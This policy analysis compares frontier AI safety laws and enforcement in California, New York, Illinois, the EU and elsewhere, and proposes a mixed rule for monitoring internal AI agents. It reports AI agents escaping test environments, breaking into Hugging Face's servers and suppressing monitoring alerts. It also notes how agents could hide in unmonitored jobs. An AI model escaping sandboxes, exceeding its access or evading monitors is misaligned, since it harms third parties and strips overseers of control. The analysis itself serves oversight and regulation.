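Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, with four categories. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

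A developer might not have to report a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in July, if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. That behavior comes closer to the fourth category, but the state would still have to show both the deception and the increased catastrophic risk.

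Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models. A company with annual revenue at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the economic model of compliance, a developer that gains more than $1 million from a single violation would profit even if it were certain to pay the penalty, not counting any harm to its reputation or losses from other lawsuits.

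### What counts as breaking a promise?

SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their own safety frameworks, but it lets them decide what to commit to. Suppose one developer commits not to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of biological weapons knowledge until outsiders have tested its safeguards. Another commits only to "consider" the results of such tests. If both have a model that scores 40% and release it without outside testing, the first developer has broken the law, but the second has probably complied as long as it considered the score.

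The best-known dispute so far is over a commitment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

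OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. Under the older framework, it rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

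Anyone can compare the framework with the reports OpenAI published for each model, so a small nonprofit could make the accusation without inside information. The harder question, which a court would have to decide, is whether an assessment under one framework can satisfy a promise in another. The court might also have to decide whether three releases without ratings count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or as twelve, with each missing category counted separately.

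SB 53 allows a developer to release a model it considers extremely dangerous, provided the developer follows its own framework and publishes what the law requires. The "critical" rating therefore doesn't breach the law. A complaint has to be about an assessment or safeguard that the developer promised but didn't carry out.

Developers have a reason to promise less, because the more precisely a framework describes a safeguard, the easier it is for an outsider to prove that the safeguard was missing. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification. A developer that expects to miss its own threshold could therefore raise the threshold first and accept the bad publicity.

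Many promises concern things outsiders can't see, such as whether staff reviewed a safeguard before release. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a violation, the state would usually need internal messages or test results that contradict what the company published.

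Employees are the most likely source of that evidence. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off a monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

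### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's text, including the same compute and revenue thresholds. The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report, how much they can be fined and who checks their work.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
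| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This general duty would have applied whatever the developer had promised. The penalties were also ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

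The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains that ban, but it requires slightly more of a framework than California's law does. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording could help an official reject a vague framework, though no court has interpreted it yet.

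New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and people to contact. An official can easily check whether a developer has filed, but the statement doesn't cover how safe the models are.

Two other New York bills would address gaps in the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would order the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would give officials something to enforce besides the developer's own promises, but they would still have to turn "unreasonable" into something an inspector can check. The other bill, also from the State Senate,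 would require an annual report by an outside verifier on where the developer had broken its framework and where the framework was too unclear to judge.

Illinois has already adopted an audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the requirement as part of a shift from self-reporting by developers to independent verification.

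The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has some sensible protections. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

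The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system that produced so many false readings. Under the Illinois Senate's text, a developer couldn't pay extra for a good report, but it could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

A perfectly honest audit would also leave the main gap open, because the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises. If the developer promised very little and did it, the auditor should report that it complied.

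### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws by requiring developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe how they deal with them. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add models below the EU threshold.

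Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

The duty to evaluate prescribes a practice, while the duty to assess and mitigate is management-based. The requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity sets no number and prescribes no method, so it is closest to a general duty. An inspector would find these words almost as hard to apply as "unreasonable risk". But the Commission can reject a developer's view of what is adequate, whereas California's attorney general has to start from the developer's own framework when alleging that the developer broke its promises.

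The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Developers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

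The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and others. Signing is voluntary. A developer that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

The code's Safety and Security chapter asks developers to write a framework, as California does, but it prescribes more of the contents. Developers must always consider four risks, the same four that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. For each, the developer defines tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. Before release, it explains its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can object. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too.

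If a company uses one document for both California and the EU, California can enforce promises that the company wrote partly for the EU. This may be happening in the dispute over OpenAI's missing ratings.

The chapter is more like a design standard in its security provisions. It lists specific measures for protecting model weights, but a developer may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives. This equivalence clause leaves the AI Office to judge whether the alternative is as good.

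The code also sets shorter reporting deadlines than California does. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this category much more easily than California's definition.

Some American legislators have considered borrowing the European rules. Another Illinois General Assembly bill, separate from the one that became law, would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol comply with part of the state's rules by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice.

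### How a European standard creates a presumption

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules require risk management, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, among other things. Harmonised standards are supposed to make these broad requirements specific enough for a company to follow and an inspector to check.

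The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for the EU AI Act. A joint committee of experts, many of them from industry, drafts the standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

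Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its rankings agree with those of experienced recruiters 85% of the time. Without a standard, the company has to persuade the authority that 85% is an appropriate level of accuracy and that it measured this properly. If there is a standard, the company could instead show that it used the standard's test and met its requirements, and the authority would then have to find any weakness itself. The presumption of compliance doesn't cover anything outside the standard, such as a legal duty that the committee that wrote it left out.

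A harmonised standard therefore works much like New Zealand's acceptable solutions for buildings. Companies may use a different method, but they lose the presumption of conformity and have to show that they comply. Small companies will probably follow the standard closely, as small builders did with the acceptable solutions. If the standard has a serious flaw, many products could share it and still be presumed to comply.

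The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, before the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. They were still unfinished in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for AI that forms part of products such as medical devices. Without the standards, companies had no agreed way to prove that they met the law's requirements, which shows how much a broadly worded law can depend on technical documents.

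### The US federal government and China

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI safety. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a bill before Congress has not passed despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wants governments to require companies to secure their systems, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government support in negotiating an international slowdown with China.

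In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its act seven months later despite the administration's opposition. A federal statute could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

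Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, by October 2026, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out. Self-regulation can influence what companies do, but the promises in such a framework are useful to outsiders only if they are specific and somebody can act when a company breaks them. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

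A government can also control releases informally, by asking a developer to hold a model back. If officials don't publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether they are applying a limit on capabilities, judging the developer's safeguards or acting for some other reason. The developer can't prepare for the decision, and the public can't check whether officials treat competing developers the same way. Secrecy may be justified for some details, since a published list of dangerous cyber capabilities could help an attacker. Secrecy about who decides, what kind of evidence counts and how a developer can appeal would be harder to justify.

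China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could go beyond testing before release to address risks that arise during training or use. But the phrase "whole life cycle" doesn't specify the type of standard. Developers might have to isolate a model from the internet during training, which would be a design standard, or keep a finished product's rate of dangerous answers below a set maximum, which would be a performance standard.

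### Enforcement so far

The first accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned another OpenAI release. Nolan (2026) reported it in February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. But the largest case so far, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November, relies on older laws. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

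The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

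OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says that since the incident it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

A public nuisance claim works like a general duty. The state has to persuade a judge that the company's conduct endangers the public, but doesn't need to show that the company broke a rule about sandboxes or monitoring. The unfair competition claim rests partly on Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models and did not follow its own internal policies.

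The state may be using these laws partly because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those under other laws. If the state wins, somebody will have to decide what a safe testing environment requires. A court could then turn a very general duty into a detailed design standard, but only for one company and after the harm.

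The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence. SB 53 gives no agency the right to inspect a developer's systems. The attorney general served a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. An inspector with a standing right to see the logs would not have to rely on either side's account of the company's cooperation.

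### Should companies write the rules that bind them?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the main criticism of SB 53 in an interview with Forlini: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that chooses its own rules can pick ones it already meets, or ones nobody can prove it has broken.

The legislature reasoned partly that the companies have the relevant knowledge. SB 53's findings say that good policy can "leverage industry expertise" and describe the frameworks as a best practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The legislature wanted the law to make their reporting more consistent. Relying on the companies' knowledge is reasonable because safety methods change within months, and regulators can misjudge technology they don't understand, as the officials who approved New Zealand's leaky walls did.

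A developer's engineers may be the best people to estimate whether a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000, but they have no special expertise on whether that is low enough for the people who would be harmed. Most of those people have no share in the company's profits. The developer also pays for stricter safeguards, so it has a financial incentive to accept more risk.

A legislature could let developers draft the methods but give someone else the final decision. The EU does this to some extent, and New York's bill on minimum standards would too. But a regulator can't verify a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so its minimum standards would probably have to name practices that an inspector can check, or at least require promises specific enough that breaking them would be evident.

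Publication has some value even without a minimum. It let a watchdog find missing ratings, and legislators can compare companies' promises and copy the best parts into law. But a developer that writes a precise framework takes on more legal risk than a competitor that writes a vague one.

The table classifies the main obligations, some of which belong to more than one type. The evidence column describes what an enforcer would most likely need.

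| Obligation | Type | Evidence of a breach | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028) | Management-based | A missing document or subject | State attorney general |
| Follow that framework (same states and dates) | Management-based | Records that contradict a specific promise | State attorney general |
| Publish risk summaries at release (California now, New York and Illinois later) | Design standard | A missing or late summary | State attorney general |
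| Report critical incidents (same states) | Design standard | Records showing that the developer knew and missed the deadline | State attorney general |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois from 2028) | Design standard | No audit, or an auditor who isn't independent | Illinois attorney general |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (EU) | Management-based | A poor assessment or inadequate safeguards | European Commission |
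| Provide adequate cybersecurity (EU) | General duty | A serious gap in protection | European Commission |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems (EU) | Mixed | A failed requirement, with the burden on the authority if the company followed a harmonised standard | Mainly national authorities |
| Do not create a public nuisance (California) | General duty | Proof that the company's conduct endangers the public | California attorney general, through the courts |

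## Can required plans, safety cases or mixed rules avoid the choice?

A required plan only postpones the choice between prescribing a method and setting a result. Someone still has to decide whether the plan is good enough, which requires either safeguards to look for or a result to measure. Safety cases and mixed rules change who makes this decision and who has to prove what.

### How a required plan works

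In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by when they intervene in a firm's work. A management-based requirement applies while the firm is planning, a design standard while it is acting, and a performance standard once there is an output.

One of their examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally relied on "poke and sniff", which meant looking at carcasses and smelling them. This is a poor way to detect bacteria, and health officials linked unsafe food to about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry processors to adopt a system known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A processor has to:

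1. draw a flow chart of its production and work out what could go wrong at each step
2. find the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as the cooking stage
3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature
4. check the limits regularly and keep records
5. correct the cause when a check fails, and keep the affected food off the market.

Under HACCP, a food processor chooses the temperature, but an inspector can then compare it with the processor's records. Firms therefore write their own design and performance standards. Inspectors can also take samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food breaks the rules however good its plan looks. A regulator of frontier AI has no similar sample to take, at least for rare catastrophes.

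Some laws require only a plan. Massachusetts required factories that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The factories didn't have to carry it out or let the public read it.

A law that only requires firms to plan can still work if they overlook savings. Suppose a $20,000 study has a one in ten chance of finding a way to save a factory $100,000. The expected saving is only $10,000, so the factory won't pay for the study voluntarily. If the law requires the study and it finds the saving, the factory will carry out that part of the plan without further orders. But many AI safeguards cost money and save the developer little, so a developer that only had to plan its monitoring would have much less reason to run it.

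### When should plans work, and do they?

Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for each type of rule depend on how much it costs the government to measure results and on how much firms differ from each other and change over time.

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar firms, stable technology** | Design or performance standard | Design standard |
| **Different firms or changing technology** | Performance standard | Management-based requirement |

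The bottom right cell is the hardest situation for a regulator, and a required plan may be the best option left. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the benefit of such a plan is only potential. If the regulator can't make firms take the public's interests seriously when they plan, firms probably won't carry out costly plans in a way that helps the public.

There is some evidence that required plans reduce harm. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear (2007), who found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states that had adopted planning laws like the one in Massachusetts. They also cite Minor and Parrett's (2017) study of a HACCP rule for fruit juice as evidence that such rules reduce foodborne illness.

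Pollution and food poisoning are common enough for researchers to count. Major accidents in pipelines and offshore drilling are much rarer, and these are among the industries where the National Academies found little systematic evidence. So the evidence for required plans is strongest for frequent harms and much weaker for the rare disasters that frontier AI laws are mostly about.

### Is AI too varied for fixed rules?

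Coglianese and Crum think AI belongs in the bottom right cell. AI systems differ in structure, training data and uses, all of which keep changing. One database lists more than 1,000 risks. A regulator can't foresee all of them, so Coglianese and Crum want firms to keep AI on a "leash", meaning a required risk management system with continuous human oversight. They contrast this with "guardrails", their word for fixed design and performance standards.

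For example, a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems might not prevent discrimination, because a model could still learn from postcodes, which can correlate with race. The ban could even make discrimination worse if it kept developers from using data on race to look for it.

They make exceptions for narrow uses. An AI braking system can be given the same test as any other brakes. A law could also require a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to self-harm.

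Their argument is strong for AI as a whole, which includes self-driving cars, social media feeds and software that ranks job applicants. It is weaker for the few companies that frontier AI laws cover. These companies are quite similar in that they all store weights in files, run agents on large clusters of chips and need to keep some of those agents off the internet. Their logging and security measures also change more slowly than their models do. By Coglianese and Lazer's own conditions, design standards should suit security and logging, and plans should suit dangers that nobody has yet defined.

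Coglianese and Crum would probably accept much of this, because they say fixed rules can accompany a management system when the best practice is clear. The remaining disagreement is about how many practices are clear enough for fixed rules.

Human oversight can fail too. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell what she was. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That's possible, but the car already had a person assigned to supervise it. Human attention is an operated measure, and an inspector can't verify it by reading a plan.

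### Is the plan any good?

The main objection to management-based rules is that an inspector can verify that a plan exists much more easily than that it is good. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" and want audits to prevent this. But an auditor can mean three different things by a good result:

| Question | What the auditor needs | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
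| Does the plan exist and cover every required subject? | The plan and the law | Minutes of reading |
| Does the developer follow it? | Records, interviews and unannounced tests | Days or weeks, if the promises are specific |
| Would the plan prevent enough harm if the developer followed it? | Technical expertise and a standard to judge against | Sometimes impossible |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for California and EU law, shows why the third question matters. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to released models, but they apply to internally used models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. An inspector who only confirmed that the framework existed would not have checked whether it covered a model like the internal one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

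ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a US federal law, separates the second question from the third. Examiners would check both whether a developer follows its published framework ("compliance") and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards ("adequacy"). Private examiners could eventually take over some compliance checks, but the government would always judge adequacy, because that judgement also informs the next standards.

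The law would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five kinds of risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). For each risk, the developer would explain why its testing is sufficient and state the test result at which it must act.

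ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them, which addresses the complaint that companies choose their own rules. The regulator would still have to decide whether the standards should require specific safeguards or specific results.

The blueprint also makes it hard to loosen a standard. The regulator could relax a technical requirement when technology improves, but only if the public keeps at least the same margin of safety. Nobody can yet measure that margin for an AI catastrophe, so an outdated requirement might stay in force because the regulator couldn't show that its replacement was as safe.

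### Who would examine the developers?

ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks there is no healthy market in independent AI verification yet. Private firms could join later, one type of risk at a time, once an official certified that enough qualified firms existed.

| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government | None |
| Two | Government | Accredited firm that the developer chooses |
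| Three | Accredited firm that the developer chooses | Accredited firm that the government assigns |

The government would conduct some examinations in every phase, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the private firms' work. The regulator would pay examiners from a fund that developers paid into. The law would cap the share of an examiner's revenue that could come from one developer, require examiners to rotate, and restrict staff moves between examiners and developers. If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate.

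This deals with several of the problems that weakened New Zealand's private certifiers, and it resembles the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once someone else chose, paid and checked them. The second examiner is particularly useful. If a developer's chosen examiner finds one problem and the assigned examiner finds eight, the regulator knows to investigate the difference. But two examiners who use the same bad test will agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

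ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of expertise. Six developers and five kinds of risk would already mean 30 examinations in each cycle, or 60 with two examiners. But experience with building inspection suggests expertise could be the bigger problem. England's new building regulator was slow partly because it couldn't find enough qualified staff, and AI companies can pay much higher salaries than a government. ARI's suggestion to use a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules might help.

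If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants further development or deployment to stop until they settle it, so the developer bears the burden of any unresolved doubt.

### How a safety case moves the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A plan lists what the developer will do, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why those steps are enough.

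Suppose a developer wants to spend two months training a model that can write and run code. Its main claim is that the model won't damage any system outside the training cluster. The argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet | Failed attacks by skilled testers | A route that the testers missed |
| Staff would notice an attempt to escape | Alerts for planted violations | A kind of attempt that the monitor doesn't recognise |
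| Staff could stop the model in time | Timed drills on running jobs | Damage done before anyone gives the order |

Under California's law, an official who doubts one of these claims has to show that the developer broke a promise or misled the public. If a law required an approved safety case, the official could ask for better evidence, and the developer couldn't start until it provided some.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company wants certain documents before a training run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted complexity.

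*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes some useful safeguards against wishful thinking in OpenAI's guidelines. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

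If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 66%. Real reviewers aren't independent, since they read the same document and work for the same company. The vetoes make it easier for a worried leader to stop a run, but they don't give anyone outside OpenAI that power.

In November, OpenAI described four kinds of safeguards: training the model to behave well, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, the safety review before each new stage covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

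The safety case has to change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think good behaviour alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using the model outside isolation, the company relies more on the model's behaviour, so it tests the model first, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. The research-stage safety case can't justify this use, because its most important claim, that the model has no way out of isolation, is no longer true.

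### How a safety case can fail

A safety case can fail because one of its premises is false. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have argued that its cybersecurity evaluation was safe because the environment had no internet access. The models escaped through a service, but the argument would have looked sound until 5 July, when staff began to treat that service's failure as a security incident.

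The people who write a safety case may also start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for about thirty years. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and announced a release date may find it just as hard to look for reasons not to release it.

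An outside critic can help, but needs enough access to find what a safety case leaves out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access".

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

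OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Some restrictions are reasonable, because internal messages contain private and commercially sensitive information. But employees are often the ones who know that a monitor misses certain jobs or that a test environment has a connection nobody removed. Assessors who can't speak to them are more likely to check only the claims the developer chose to make.

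The final risk is that the official who reads the case can't judge it. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, and a regulator with few experts may approve it because it looks thorough. In practice, the developer then doesn't carry the burden of proof that the law places on it.

### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed changing the type of rule as the field matures. Governments would begin by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles. They would also supervise developers closely and quickly build up their own expertise. More specific rules would probably follow as people learned which practices work.

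Legislators have since adopted something like the broad principles, but supervision lags because California's law gives no agency a right of inspection. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases under criteria it hasn't specified. That gives officials a lot of influence, but developers and the public can't learn from their decisions which practices are good enough.

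Company practice has become more specific much faster. After admitting to gaps in its monitoring in August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, with models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, OpenAI required monitoring whenever it used tools. By November the company was monitoring all research and internal use of frontier models.

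A law that copied the June version of this policy would have been out of date by the autumn. But every change increased the share of activity that OpenAI monitored, so a legal minimum for coverage set in August would still have been useful in November. The best way to detect bad behaviour is less settled, but legislators can write rules for the parts of the field that have matured without waiting for the rest.

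### When can a firm use a different method?

An equivalence clause keeps the main advantage of a design standard, because most firms will use the prescribed method and an inspector will know what to look for.

These clauses can have little effect if a large market rejects the alternatives they allow, as happened with oil tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a 1990 US law required tankers to have double hulls, with a gap between an outer and an inner skin. MARPOL later required double hulls too, but it allows other designs that protect equally well against spills in collisions and groundings. The International Maritime Organization has approved an alternative, but the United States doesn't accept it, so owners have little reason to order a tanker that can't trade there.

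AI developers could face the same problem if California accepted a new safeguard and the EU didn't. ARI proposes a kind of equivalence between federal and state rules. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

Naval architects can at least compare hulls by calculating how much oil each would spill in a standard set of accidents. An equivalence clause for AI also needs a common measure, because without one a developer and a regulator can argue indefinitely about whether two safeguards are equally good.

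### A mixed rule for monitoring AI agents

The following hypothetical rule applies to AI agents that a frontier developer uses internally and that can run code or use other tools. It combines a design standard for records, a performance standard for detection, an equivalence clause and a review date.

| Part | Requirement | What an inspector can check on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record every action in logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and keep them for two years | Whether the logs exist and contain recent jobs |
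| Coverage | Monitor at least 98% of the computing hours that these agents use | Last month's coverage, if the data centre keeps separate records |
| Detection | Raise an alert within 30 minutes for at least 90 of the 100 violations that the regulator plants each quarter | A few trials, but not the detection rate |
| Response | Pause the agent unless staff rule out a problem within 30 minutes of the alert | One drill, and records of past alerts |
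| Equivalence | A developer may use another monitor that does at least as well on the same planted violations | Nothing, until a developer applies |
| Review | The regulator changes the planted violations every quarter and reviews the whole rule after two years | Only that the dates exist |

Logging is the easiest part to check immediately. The inspector could take 150 agent jobs at random from the data centre's records and look for each in the developer's logs. If all 150 are there, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of jobs are missing from them. This doesn't show that anyone reads the logs, so the rule needs the other parts.

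If monitoring adds a 20% overhead, as OpenAI estimates, raising coverage from 80% to 98% would take extra computing equal to about 3.6% of what the agents use. Developers would probably prefer to leave out routine jobs that use little computing, but an agent can use those jobs to avoid the monitor. The inspector should therefore check which jobs make up the unmonitored 2%.

The regulator sets the detection test because a developer could otherwise choose violations that its monitor already catches. With 100 planted violations, a monitor that catches 95% would pass about 99% of the time, and one that catches 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. A monitor that catches exactly 90% would pass slightly more than half the time, so developers would aim well above the 90% limit.

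The 30 minutes would start when the planted violation occurs. OpenAI's August target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged something concerning. That is a sensible target for staff, but OpenAI would meet it even if the system never detected anything.

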